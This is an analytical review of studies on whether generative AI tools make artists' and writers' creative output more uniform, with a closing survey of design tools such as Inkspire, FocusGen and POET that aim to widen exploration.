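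Content novelty concerns subject matter. A captioning model, BLIP-2, described each picture, and a language model turned the description into an embedding, so a knight riding a snail scores much the same in oils as in pixel art. For visual novelty, the image model DINOv2 produced an embedding directly from the picture. Zhou and Lee say this captures pixel-level style, but DINOv2 also picks out parts of objects, so a new subject can change the visual score too.

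Both scores measure distance from earlier works. The researchers started with a collection of works posted before April 2022 and calculated how far each of the next month's works was from everything in the collection. They then added that month's works to the collection and repeated the calculation for the following month.

A low average novelty score means that a work is similar to most of what already exists. Novelty is related to collective diversity, but a high novelty score doesn't guarantee that works differ from one another. If a thousand artists all drew the same new creature in one month, each drawing would score high on novelty even though the drawings would be nearly identical.

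### A higher peak and a lower average

| Measure | Change after adoption, relative to other artists |
|---|---|
| Works posted per month | About +50% at first, +100% the next month |
| Favourites per view | From 2% to 3% by the sixth month |
| Average content novelty | Fell |
| Peak content novelty | Rose |
| Average visual novelty | Fell |
| Peak visual novelty | Fell |

Artists' output rose by about 7 works in the month they adopted image generators and by 15 in the next. The increase later settled at about 25%, according to the Digital Business Institute's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art* (2024). The often-cited 50% rise in favourites means one more favourite per hundred views. The rise in peak content novelty is the least certain result, since it was only marginally significant in the first several months.

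In this invented example, an artist's peak novelty rises while her average novelty falls. Before adopting an image generator, she posts four works with novelty scores of 0.50, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.60, so her average is 0.55 and her peak is 0.60. After adopting it, she posts six portraits of elves at 0.45 each, a greenhouse on a whale at 0.60 and an orchestra of teapots at 0.70. Her peak rises to 0.70, but the elf portraits lower her average to 0.50.

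Posting more can by itself raise an artist's peak novelty, because the highest of eight scores is likely to exceed the highest of four. A higher peak therefore doesn't prove that the tool helped anyone think of stranger subjects. The fall in peak visual novelty is stronger evidence of a change, because it happened even though adopters were posting more. Zhou and Lee suggest that adopters settled on a preferred style, helped by formulaic prompts and by shared versions of the models that others had tuned to produce a particular look.

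Adopters whose subjects became more novel tended to get more favourites, however original their earlier work was. Those who already had the most unusual styles tended to get fewer when they made their visuals even more unusual. These results don't show that novel subjects made the works better, because they are correlations and favourites measure popularity on the platform.

### Productivity and dilution effects

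In a follow-up study, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) tested how much of the new content came from artists posting more work. They studied 31,076 creators of digital art between August 2021 and December 2023, and matched adopters with non-adopters who had posted about as often before Midjourney appeared and were about as prominent on the platform.

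They again turned captions of the works into embeddings, compressed these to five dimensions, and found the smallest convex shape that enclosed them all. In two dimensions, this is like stretching a rubber band around pins on a board. The pins at the band's corners are the works with the most extreme subjects, which the researchers counted as new ideas. Each collection also included descriptions of 21,384 fine-art paintings, so a subject well within the range of existing art wouldn't count as new.

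Artists who post more works tend to have more corner works, so Zhou and colleagues made the comparison twice. With all works included, adopters had on average 2.2% more corner works than the matched non-adopters after Midjourney's first version. The researchers then randomly removed about 48% of the adopters' works, so that adopters had no more works than the non-adopters. In this second comparison, adopters had 2.1% fewer corner works.

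The gap of about 4.3 percentage points between these results is the productivity effect, the extra new ideas that come from making more works. The shortfall at equal volume is the dilution effect, in which each work is less likely to be new. For example, if 5% of an artist's works are unusual and the artist posts four a month, the chance of at least one unusual work that month is 19%. If the artist then posts eight a month with AI but only 4% are unusual, the chance rises to 28%.

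Zhou and colleagues also looked for a human-AI effect, in which working with the tool would make each piece more likely to be new. They found no evidence of one.

Adopters made nearly twice as many works, with 2.2% more corners. That doesn't mean the other works were copies, because doubling the number of pins in the same area adds few corners when most of the new pins land inside the band. Comparing equal numbers of works is fairer, and the difference is then small.

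Dilution may occur because artists put less effort into each piece. HKU Bulletin's *Artists’ Dilemma* (2026) describes an experiment in which 219 professional and student artists made works inspired by literary texts in two 150-minute sessions. In the second session, 168 of them could use AI. Works made with AI improved quickly but levelled off after about an hour, when many artists stopped. Works made without AI kept improving until the deadline. Judges assessed quality rather than novelty, so the experiment supports this explanation only indirectly.

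### Who contributed the new subjects

Before image generators, the most successful 10% of future adopters made nearly 35% of their group's corner works. Their share grew after Midjourney's release, then fell to about 23% by the end of 2023. Among non-adopters, the top 10%'s share stayed above 30% throughout.

Zhou and colleagues call the top 20% of contributors "masterminds" and the other 80% a "hive mind". The masterminds contributed new subjects repeatedly, while most of the others did so only occasionally. In late 2023, a wider group of adopters contributed, so the growth no longer depended on a few people.

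The artists labeled "masterminds" mainly posted more, making 4.4 times as many works as the others, so the label is flattering. The researchers also ranked artists by their contributions over the whole period, which means they partly selected the top group for the success they then described. Artists who had explored little before adopting image generators increased their output the most and gained the most new subjects from them. Those who had already explored widely hardly changed how much they posted.

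After Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022, adopters' range of subjects began to grow faster than non-adopters'. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to open models, which users can train on niche subjects and control more closely. They found no immediate effect after Midjourney's first version in February 2022, but this is weak evidence about closed models because nearly all adoption in Zhou and Lee's earlier data came after May 2022, so few artists could have shown an effect in February.

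A corner work may not reflect a good idea, or any idea at all. If the captioning model describes a muddled picture wrongly, the odd caption could place the work at the edge. A new combination of familiar subjects could fall inside the band and go uncounted. The measure also leaves out style, so the wider range of subjects doesn't contradict the earlier finding that adopters' styles narrowed.

### Whether adoption caused the changes

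Artists chose whether to adopt image generators, so part of the change could come from renewed enthusiasm for art, which may lead someone to post more, explore new subjects and try new software. Zhou and Lee tested for such bursts of interest and concluded that they did not drive the results. The follow-up also compared adopters with a weighted mix of non-adopters whose earlier subjects covered a similar range, and the main pattern remained. Neither check can rule out every hidden difference, and Zhou and colleagues call their findings "suggestive of a causal relationship".

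Tags also miss artists who hide their use of AI. These artists are counted as non-adopters, so the two groups look more alike and any effect usually looks smaller. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a comparison group with 30% hidden adopters, their estimates shrank by about half but kept the same sign.

Image generators also affected artists who didn't use them. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a platform for anime and manga art, after the launch of the NovelAI image generator in October 2022. Established illustrators, almost none of whom took up AI, posted 10.1% less relative to comic artists, whose work the tool handled less well. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found a 21% drop among digital artists on DeviantArt who did not use AI, relative to craft artists, after the site added an image generator.

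If the non-adopters in Zhou and Lee's study cut back in the same way, the comparison overstates the increase in adopters' output. For example, if adopters' output rose by 12.5% while non-adopters' output fell by 10%, adopters would appear to have gained 25% (1.125 ÷ 0.9 = 1.25).

Novelty scores could shift for the same reason. Before the launch, about 20% of the tags used by the most exposed illustrators on Pixiv were tags that later became common on AI pictures. That share fell by about two percentage points afterwards, and they also spread their work over more franchises, such as Pokémon and Naruto. If non-adopters elsewhere moved away from the subjects common in AI pictures, adopters would seem to lose novelty by comparison without changing what they drew. The shift in tags was small, so it probably wouldn't explain the whole fall in novelty.

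A before-and-after comparison of artists on Pixiv also leaves out most of the AI-generated work there. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90% of it, and they have no earlier work on the platform to compare with. Fewer than 0.5% of established creators made AI their main method. The newcomers averaged about 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators, and they may do the most to change what visitors see.

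The artists in the follow-up used a platform that caters to hobbyists, and both studies cover early models. Newer models may produce a wider or narrower range of styles, and professionals working for clients may be more selective about what they publish.

### Field data from 2025 and 2026

A policy change at a stock-image marketplace allowed a comparison that depended less on artists' own choices. In December 2022, the marketplace announced that it would accept labelled AI images except in its branded markets, where the pictures show real companies or products. Goldberg and Lam (2025) compared 1,445 groups of images open to AI with 395 branded groups closed to it in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*.

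Starting about six months after the announcement, the open groups received 119% more new images than the comparison predicted, while the number made without AI fell by about 20%. New images also became less like the older ones. Variety, which Goldberg and Lam measured as the spread of distances from the old average, rose by 0.005 from a typical value of 0.081, or about 6%. Their introduction gives the increase as 28% to 35%, which doesn't fit these estimates. Among images made without AI, variety fell by about 4%.

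This spread, like an average distance, can grow when the new pictures form a tight cluster of their own, so the increase doesn't show that AI images differ from one another. Goldberg and Lam's maps of eight markets show AI images clustering in areas that earlier pictures had left empty. An abstract of their revised study, in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), emphasizes this clustering more, describing AI images as "heavily concentrated" and reporting that work made without AI moved into niches.

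De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for convergence among people who all used AI. They analysed about 6 million prompts posted between October 2023 and April 2024 on CivitAI, a site for sharing versions of Stable Diffusion. After removing exact repeats, they counted a prompt as a near-duplicate if it shared at least 16 of its first 20 words with another. The proportion of near-duplicates rose from 68–73% in the first four months to over 83% in April. Image variety, measured by Vendi score, increased until February and then fell. Months and user groups with more repetitive wording tended to have less varied images.

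The count of near-duplicates probably exaggerates the change. In January 2024, the popular model Pony Diffusion introduced standard quality tags such as "score_9", which appeared in about 40% of prompts by February. Users often put these tags first, so the tags make up much of the 20 words being compared. The number of different prompts per month also more than tripled, which makes a near match easier to find. The decline in image variety is better evidence of convergence, but its cause is unclear. Many people switching to one model could make both prompts and images more alike, even if repeated words had no effect on the images.

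In another study reported by HKU Bulletin, Yulin Fang and colleagues analysed 415,906 digital paintings by 3,355 artists on a sales platform that requires artists to disclose AI use. AI use was associated with more creative subject matter but not more creative style. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Lee, but HKU Business School's *Van Gogh in the Chip* specifies that the sample consists of works the artists made themselves. The studies can therefore both be right if artists post many typical AI images but also take new subjects from the tool into their own paintings. Artists already looking for new subjects may also be more likely to try AI. Using AI did not bring higher prices, which depended mainly on the artist's reputation and on radically new visual styles.

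## Nineteen studies pooled

Unlike the platform studies, experiments can assign AI tools at random. Most experiments on homogenisation have asked people to write or list ideas rather than make pictures. Much of the argument goes back to two text experiments published in 2024.

### Short stories and stuffed toys

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third had no AI. The others could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence starting idea, either once or up to five times, and 88% of them did so at least once. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

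Readers rated stories by writers offered up to five ideas as 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful. Useful meant suitable for the audience and likely to make a publishable book. For writers offered one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand gained the most, while the highest scorers' ratings hardly changed.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale up to 100. Scores rose by 0.87 points when writers had one AI idea and by 0.72 when they had up to five. Scores for stories written without AI spanned 8.10 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. This doesn't mean the stories were 10% more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains by using AI while readers get a narrower range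 of stories.

Each writer submitted only one story, so the experiment couldn't show whether individuals also explored less. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) collected many ideas from each person in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*. They analysed responses from 33 people, who had eight minutes for each of four problems, such as making a stuffed toy more fun or imagining very weak gravity. Participants used ChatGPT (version 3.5, now long outdated) for two problems, and for the other two they used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with advice such as "Turn it upside down".

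With ChatGPT, people's ideas were closer to the average of everyone's ideas (p = 0.038). But each person's own ideas were about as spread out as with the cards, and those ideas covered more categories (8.6 versus 6.8). Ana, Ben and Chloe's invented library posters followed the same pattern.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gave different users similar ideas but did not make individual users more fixated. The prompts support the first conclusion, since 31 of the 36 people originally recruited pasted the task's wording into ChatGPT, and so many of them were reading answers to the same question. People can also notice and correct repetition in their own lists, but they can't see anyone else's.

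The evidence against individual fixation is weaker. With 33 people, a small increase in fixation could easily go unnoticed, and the study compared ChatGPT with another tool rather than with unaided work. Someone could also produce a varied list by copying eight different suggestions from ChatGPT. Unlike the avatar researchers, Anderson and colleagues did not count features copied from a known example.

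### The pooled estimate

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is a meta-analysis of results of this kind. According to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), it covers studies published between 2022 and early 2026 that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. Many of the studies measured similarity with embeddings, and some used expert ratings. The meta-analysis included 18 articles containing 19 studies, which reported 61 effect sizes.

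The effect size, d, is the difference between average similarity with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference version of the work, reports a pooled d of 0.334, with more similar work when AI was used. Anderson and colleagues' group-level difference was somewhat larger, at 0.47.

The 61 effect sizes are not 61 independent results. One study might compare the same 100 stories by three measures, and a lucky draw of participants would affect all three. De Rooij and Biskjaer therefore used a three-level model, which has this general form:

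measured effect = overall average + difference between studies + difference within the study + sampling error.

The model estimates how much results vary between and within studies, so a study with many measures doesn't count as many separate studies. At the extreme, if all results within each study were identical, treating the 61 results as independent would make the average look about 1.8 times as precise as it is (√(61/19)).

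A pooled average can also be too high if studies that found no effect go unpublished. Reviewers usually look for this by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. De Rooij and Biskjaer conclude that publication bias doesn't explain their result, which also held when they varied the analysis. But with only 19 studies, such checks can miss a moderate bias.

If similarity scores with and without AI follow bell curves of equal spread, a d of 0.334 means that about 87% of the two curves overlap. If we pick one AI-assisted work and one unaided work at random, the AI-assisted one has the higher similarity score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The formulas are:

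- overlap = 2Φ(−d/2) = 2Φ(−0.167) ≈ 0.87
- chance of the higher score = Φ(d/√2) = Φ(0.236) ≈ 0.59

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The effect is small. A d of 0.334 means that average similarity rose by about a third of a standard deviation, not that a third of the diversity disappeared. If unaided works have an average similarity of 0.50, this d corresponds to an increase to 0.51 when the standard deviation is 0.03, or to 0.54 when it is 0.12. Neither figure measures how many distinct ideas the group lost.

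### Differences by task and setting

The studies covered four types of task: open-ended divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art. Homogenisation was strongest in idea generation, where people had to solve a defined problem such as improving public transport. It was weaker in open-ended tasks such as listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan suggests that people rely more on predictable suggestions when a task demands specific solutions. The studies also used different models, participants and measures, so the type of task may not fully explain the difference. A design brief is more like the public transport problem than the paperclip task, so designers have some reason to expect the stronger effect.

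De Rooij and Biskjaer also pooled comparisons from outside the laboratory, such as essays and artworks published before and after AI tools became common. These showed a small but statistically significant fall in diversity. The result comes from few studies, and other things changed over the same years.

A third analysis covered people who did a new task after they had stopped using AI. Their work still tended to be more alike, though de Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. In one study of this kind, *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 31 students did creative tasks with ChatGPT for five days while 30 worked alone. Everyone worked without ChatGPT the day before, the day after and about a month later.

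The ChatGPT group's creativity ratings were higher during the five days but fell back once the tool was gone. The increase in similarity lasted longer. The average similarity of the ChatGPT group's answers rose from 0.35 before the experiment to 0.39 a month afterwards, while the other group's fell from 0.36 to 0.33.

That last comparison relies on a single task, listing uses for a sponge. The students who used ChatGPT had also shared a source of examples for five days, and the others had not. A shared teacher or book might have had the same lasting effect, which could be tested by giving one to a third group. The paper is also inconsistent about creativity after a month. The text reports no difference, but one table shows significantly higher novelty among former ChatGPT users (p = 0.038).

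### When only some people use AI

Most of these comparisons set a group with AI against a group without it, whereas in ordinary life the two mix. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for the mixture. If a share x of people use AI, a random pair of works contains two AI-assisted works with probability x², two unaided ones with probability (1 − x)², and one of each otherwise. Average diversity is therefore:

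If x is the share of work made with AI, the diversity of all the work combined is (1 − x)² × diversity without AI + x² × diversity with AI + 2x(1 − x) × difference between the two kinds of work.

In an invented example, unaided works differ from one another by 0.60 on average and AI-assisted works by 0.40. The result depends on how much the two kinds of work differ from each other.

| Share using AI | Kinds differ by 0.60 | Kinds differ by 0.70 |
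|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the last column, diversity rises at first because AI adds a new kind of work, then falls. The stock marketplace Goldberg and Lam studied may have been in the rising phase. A platform where half the artists use AI could look as varied as before, then lose a third of its diversity if the other half started using it too.

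Nguyen and colleagues estimated these quantities from 50 answers per task for each way of working. Participants explained why stars might be vanishing from the sky, for example, or wrote very short stories from three given words. Diversity generally fell as adoption rose. It fell most if everyone copied the model's answer, and less when people edited the model's draft or had the model finish theirs. The loss was smaller still when people went back and forth with the model over ideas and a mixture of models was used.

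### Rewards for originality

Participants in a paid experiment may accept the first usable suggestion because they gain nothing by standing out. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested whether a reward for originality changes this. In the first experiment, 200 people wrote short stories. In the second, 400 wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. In each experiment, half the participants had a chat assistant based on GPT-5 mini, which they had to use at least once. Half were promised a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality.

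The assistant still made work more alike. On embedding-based measures, AI-assisted texts were significantly more similar than unaided ones in 19 of 28 tests across the two experiments. The assistant's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted, so people had already removed much of the similarity themselves.

Among people using AI, the originality bonus made the camera pitches significantly more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The stories mostly shifted in the same direction, but those differences could have been due to chance. Even with the bonus, people using AI produced less varied work than people writing alone.

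The reward affected how much AI text people kept more than how much they prompted. In the pitch experiment, the typical share of a text copied word for word from the assistant was 67% with the originality bonus and 87% with the quality bonus, while time spent prompting hardly differed. Story writers in the originality group spent up to 50% longer on prompts without a matching gain in variety. Jo and Raghavan infer that much of the recovered variety came from people's own editing. This part of the analysis is exploratory, and people who keep less AI text may differ in other ways, such as writing skill.

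Only the most original entries could win the originality bonus, while everyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus, so the experiment can't separate the effect of asking for originality from the effect of competition. Pitches written for the originality bonus also scored slightly lower on technical quality. But they were still more varied than other pitches with the same quality score, so lower quality doesn't explain the difference.

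Experience with AI tools did not stop people from producing similar work. Those who kept more of the assistant's text produced work that was more alike, and they also reported more experience with such tools.

### From text to images

Visual art was one of the four task types in de Rooij and Biskjaer's review, but most of the tools were text-based. Dolan does not report how many of the 19 studies involved images. The pooled figure of 0.334 is therefore mainly an estimate for writing and listing ideas, and I would not use it to predict how similar a set of posters will be.

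The effect probably runs in the same direction for image generators. Designers who share one also get suggestions from the same source, and many prompts in the avatar experiment included material from the brief, much as Anderson and colleagues' participants pasted in their instructions.

The effect could be larger or smaller for images than for writing. Two people who type the same words into an image generator usually get different pictures, though sometimes only slightly different ones. But someone who can't draw can't rework a picture by hand as easily as a writer can change a sentence in a draft. If editing restores variety, people who choose among finished images may recover less of it than Jo and Raghavan's writers did, and people who only look at the images and then draw their own may recover more.

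Pictures can also become more alike in ways that a comparison of meanings would miss. The subjects and styles of the artists Zhou and Lee studied changed in different ways, and a single similarity score for images could hide a change in either.

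## Tools built to widen a designer's search

Researchers have built several tools to help people get past the first pictures or texts a generator produces. Most evaluations of these tools measured how one person's options changed. Few tested whether different people's work became less alike, which may not happen if a tool offers everyone the same wider selection. Only one experiment in this section compared finished work by different users, and it used short stories.

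### Analogies and outlines in Inkspire

Inkspire is a drawing tool for product designers. Its developers, at Carnegie Mellon University and the Toyota Research Institute, first spent a day with seven designers from a large car company. The designers found typing prompts unnatural compared with sketching, and abstract themes such as a "protective" car gave them generic results. They felt they could only use a generated design or throw it away, because the images looked "too complete" to build on.

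The tool described in *Inkspire* answers these complaints with a loop:

1. The designer types a subject and a theme, such as "car" and "protective". GPT-4 summarises the principles of car design, then suggests concrete objects from nature, architecture or fashion that convey the theme, such as a tortoise or a bunker.
2. The designer picks an object and draws a line. Stable Diffusion turns the line into a picture of a tortoise-like car, with the help of ControlNet, an add-on that makes pictures follow a drawing.
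3. The software reduces the picture to an outline and shows it faintly under the canvas, as if the designer were working on tracing paper.
4. The designer traces part of the outline or draws something different. Every stroke produces a new picture and a new outline.

To make the outline, one program divides the picture into regions and another finds the edges in it. The software keeps only the edges along boundaries between regions, which removes most of the lines caused by texture.

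The first strokes say little about the finished design, so the software starts with weak guidance and strengthens it as the drawing fills in. After n strokes,

guidance = 7 − 4 × 0.5^(n/3).

This gives 3 for an empty canvas, 5 after three strokes and 6 after six. With more strokes, it approaches 7 but never reaches it. The starting noise stays the same from stroke to stroke, which keeps the pictures consistent, but a "remix" button changes it.

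Six professional product designers and six novices with some drawing experience tested Inkspire. In a one-hour session, each designed a serene lamp and a fluid chair, using Inkspire for one and a plain ControlNet tool for the other. The ControlNet tool had a canvas, a prompt box and a button to generate a picture.

| Average | Inkspire | ControlNet |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration rating (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 3.83 |
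| Inspiration rating (1 to 7) | 5.92 | 4.00 |
| Participants' rating of their own design (1 to 7) | 5.92 | 4.58 (unclear) |
| Strokes drawn | 17.3 | 59.8 |
| Similarity between prompts | 0.51 | 0.76 |

With ControlNet, participants usually finished a drawing before generating anything, then made small changes to the prompt. One participant went from "serenity lamp" to "serenity lamp with clear glass and black base". With Inkspire, the same participant tried silk, a river and a waterfall as models for a chair.

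Part of the gap in prompt similarity comes from the study's design, because GPT-4 supplied ideas for Inkspire users while ControlNet users had to think up their own. Inkspire combined analogies, automatic pictures and outlines, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. A simple test of the analogies would be to give ControlNet users the same list. No outside judge rated the designs, and nobody counted how many kinds of idea each person tried. The developers note that people still followed one line of thought at a time.

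The evidence therefore supports the idea that Inkspire widens one person's search, but it rests mainly on users' own judgments. The developers thought the final designs looked more diverse with Inkspire, but they judged this by eye. They also warn that tools built on common models may make everyone's images look the same. The analogies could add to this, since everyone who types "protective car" gets suggestions from the same language model, and many may end up with the same analogy, such as a tortoise.

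### Rough images

Inkspire's outlines are based on earlier research in which detailed pictures caused more fixation than rough sketches. But the tool also displays every finished picture in a panel beside the canvas, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeing rougher images reduces fixation.

*Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (2026) gives the usual argument for rough prototypes in interface design, which is that they keep attention on the overall structure, while polished ones draw people into minor details too early. Rough prototypes also used to take much less work to make, but generators have largely removed that advantage. The paper cites a blind comparison with 92 participants in which AI-generated prototypes matched human-made ones on usability but scored lower on originality. The study compared prototypes by who made them, not by how finished they looked, so it doesn't show that rough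 ones would be more original.

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues designed SketchifAI to produce rough images, and studied nine students using it to design app mascots. When students drew instead of typing, the tool sent the model a hidden prompt for a "sketchy outline colour pencil drawing" with new details. One student drew a snail and got back a creature on two legs, with the spiral shell turned into a horn. The researchers hoped such misreadings would give people new ideas.

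The students, however, rated the sketch version lower than text prompts for both exploration and enjoyment, and some mistook the odd results for technical faults. The researchers hadn't told them that the roughness was intentional, and now suggest that tools should explain it. Some students also kept regenerating images until one matched the idea they already had, although the task was to look for others.

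Exploration ratings rose in the Inkspire study and fell in the SketchifAI study, but the comparisons differed. Inkspire, which added suggestions in words, was compared with another sketching tool. The SketchifAI study compared typing with a version that accepted only sketches, and adding short written tags to the sketches partly restored the exploration rating. Words may therefore have helped people explore in both studies. Neither study separated the effect of rough images from the effect of how people entered their ideas.

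Ge and Hou's results with abstract paintings suggest that less detailed material may widen a search without reducing copying. Researchers could test rough images directly by giving one group polished pictures and another group outlines of the same pictures, then counting the features each group copied and the kinds of ideas it tried.

### A simulated focus group

Designers work for audiences whose tastes differ from their own, but a tool that starts from the designer's prompt stays close to what the designer already has in mind. *FocusGen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by simulating a focus group in which every member produces a picture.

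1. **Persona.** The software takes details such as age and occupation from US census data, and a language model writes a life story of several hundred words to match. The bank holds 1,000 of these personas.
2. **Interview.** The designer selects a group by age, gender, education or income, then writes a brief and some questions. The language model answers as each persona. A persona with a background in carpentry might ask for natural timber, for example.
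3. **Generation.** The answers and life story shape a prompt for Imagen 3, Google's image generator, which draws one picture for each persona.
4. **Critique.** The language model checks the picture against the persona's preferences, notes what to keep or change, and rewrites the prompt. It makes up to five pictures this way and selects one by comparing them in pairs.

The designer receives a gallery of 20 to 30 pictures and can open any of them to read the persona's answers and criticisms.

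Choi and colleagues compared sets of nine persona pictures with sets made by a generic assistant, which was told to "think outside the box" and went through the same critique steps. They also compared two kinds of interview. One used set questions, which for a bedroom covered walls and floors, the bed, other furniture, lighting and curtains. The other was open and asked for five or more preferences in order of importance. Forty real people answered one of the two interviews about their own tastes, and the same image generator made pictures from their answers. The table gives the average embedding distance between pictures, so higher numbers mean more varied sets.

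| Task | Generic assistant | Personas, set questions | Personas, open question | People, set questions | People, open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Packaging | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Logo | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Interior | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Food | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

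With the open question, the personas' pictures were 58% more varied on average than the generic assistant's. The difference was largest for interiors, where the assistant tended to produce modern minimalist rooms. Twenty people who compared the sets by eye also found the personas' pictures more varied.

The generic assistant was a weak baseline, though, because it worked from the same short instruction for all nine pictures, while each persona had its own long text. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the gain might come from longer and more varied text rather than from the personas themselves. A harder test would be to ask the assistant for nine contrasting directions or give it nine unrelated texts.

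The open question produced more varied pictures than the set questions in all five tasks, for both people and personas. Set questions make everyone talk about the same things, so someone who mainly wants a bedroom to feel like a ship's cabin has no obvious place to mention it. The personas lost more than half of their average advantage over the generic assistant when they answered set questions. For a designer using such a tool, the choice of question may matter about as much as the personas.

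Real people still gave more varied results than personas. The difference was small for packaging, but for logos the personas' measured variety was only about half that of real people. The same image generator drew both sets, so it could evidently produce more variety than the personas got from it. Much of the shortfall must have come from the personas' preferences, which a single language model wrote for all of them. Choi and colleagues recommend using FocusGen to find directions to test with a real audience, not to replace that audience.

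It is also unclear how well the personas represent real people. In another test, the software built personas from the details and tastes of 27 real people. These people generally preferred the revised pictures to the first attempts, but their rankings agreed only weakly with their personas' rankings (a correlation of 0.26, which could be due to chance). Choi and colleagues didn't test whether people preferred pictures based on their own profile to pictures based on a stranger's.

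### Professionals' reactions and the risk of stereotypes

Sixteen creative professionals, with nearly eight years of experience on average, worked on a brief with their usual AI tool and then with FocusGen. They agreed strongly that the personas suggested ideas they hadn't thought of (6.1 out of 7), but were neutral on whether FocusGen was more effective than rewriting prompts (3.9). Because everyone had already spent time on the brief before using FocusGen, the study can't show which tool worked better.

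For a coffee festival poster, one persona produced a picture of a caffeine molecule. A participant said the idea "made sense" because that persona had a background in engineering. The professionals worked outside the United States and the personas came from American census data, so the ideas may have surprised them partly because of cultural distance.

Two participants designing a mascot for a beauty fair changed the gender of their personas and got robots for the first time, and they liked the result. Choi and colleagues point out that the link between one gender and robots may be a stereotype from the model's training, and that stereotypes are hard to notice when people are looking for surprises. The life stories don't remove this risk, because the language model wrote them from demographic labels and could have turned a stereotype into a convincing personal history, and nobody audited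 them for bias.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the software should warn designers when an idea comes almost entirely from one demographic group, so they can try it with other groups. They also want it to present the pictures as prompts for exploration, not as evidence of what an audience wants. One participant called FocusGen a good way to learn how people think "without directly conducting user research", a claim the evidence doesn't support.

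### Different starting ideas for different users

FocusGen widened the selection one designer sees. Whether two designers would produce different work depends partly on how much their galleries overlap. If each draws 25 personas at random from the bank of 1,000, they will share 0.6 personas on average (25 × 25 ÷ 1,000). If both first narrow the bank to the same 50 personas, they will share about 12. Even different personas rely on the same two models. Choi and colleagues didn't compare the designs different professionals chose.

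Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, compared different people's work, though with text instead of images. They adapted Doshi and Hauser's short story experiment by having ten AI personas, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean, write 30 plots each. Then 97 people in the UK each wrote a story. Some were offered no plot, some could use one, and others could use up to five, all drawn at random from the 300.

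The stories were no more alike when people had access to plots. Average similarity to the rest of the group was 90.6 without plots, 90.1 with one and 90.2 with up to five. The sample was small, but the plausible change in similarity ranges from about −1.4 to +0.4 points with one plot and from about −1.3 to +0.6 with up to five. Increases as large as Doshi and Hauser's (0.87 and 0.72) therefore look unlikely. In one analysis, stories in the one-plot group were more varied than unaided ones, but in a more cautious version, the difference could have been due to chance.

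The experiment had no group that received ordinary AI plots, so the comparison is across two sets of writers and two versions of the model. Wan and Kalman did run Doshi and Hauser's original prompt 30 times, and the resulting plots had an average similarity of 91.0, compared with 82.9 for plots by different personas. The personas made the starting ideas more varied, which may explain why the stories were more varied.

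Assigning plots at random may have mattered too. If all the writers had picked a favourite from the full list of 300, many might have chosen the same few. A gallery like FocusGen's lets designers choose for themselves. A studio or online platform could instead give each designer a different part of a varied collection, but nobody in these studies tried this with images.

### Dimensions to vary

Some tools break a request into dimensions that the user can change one at a time, such as a lamp's material, shape and mood. Luminate (2024) uses a language model to generate dimensions for written work, and DesignWeaver (2025) takes them from design documents to help people write prompts for product images. Choi and colleagues argue that both tools mainly help people explore variations they already suspect exist, because the dimensions come from the user's own material. This may be too strict, since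 software can still name a dimension that the user had overlooked in that material.

*POET* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for overlooked dimensions in the generated pictures. FLUX.1-dev first makes ten images from the user's prompt. A program then changes the words of the prompt, step by step, until they match the ten images as closely as possible. The new words show what the images have in common. For example, "An ancient artist is composing a piece of work" became "considering experienced beard apostle writing", which indicates that the model kept drawing bearded older men with pens.

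GPT-4o then writes new prompts that vary the shared features, for instance by asking for a young male sculptor or a young Egyptian woman. A filter favours prompts that stay close to the original request and produce pictures unlike the first ten.

In an automatic test, the average difference between pictures doubled from 0.24 to 0.48. But the difference reached 0.41 when GPT-4o varied the prompts without knowing what the pictures had in common. About 70% of the gain therefore came from rewriting the prompt in several ways, which a designer can do with any chatbot.

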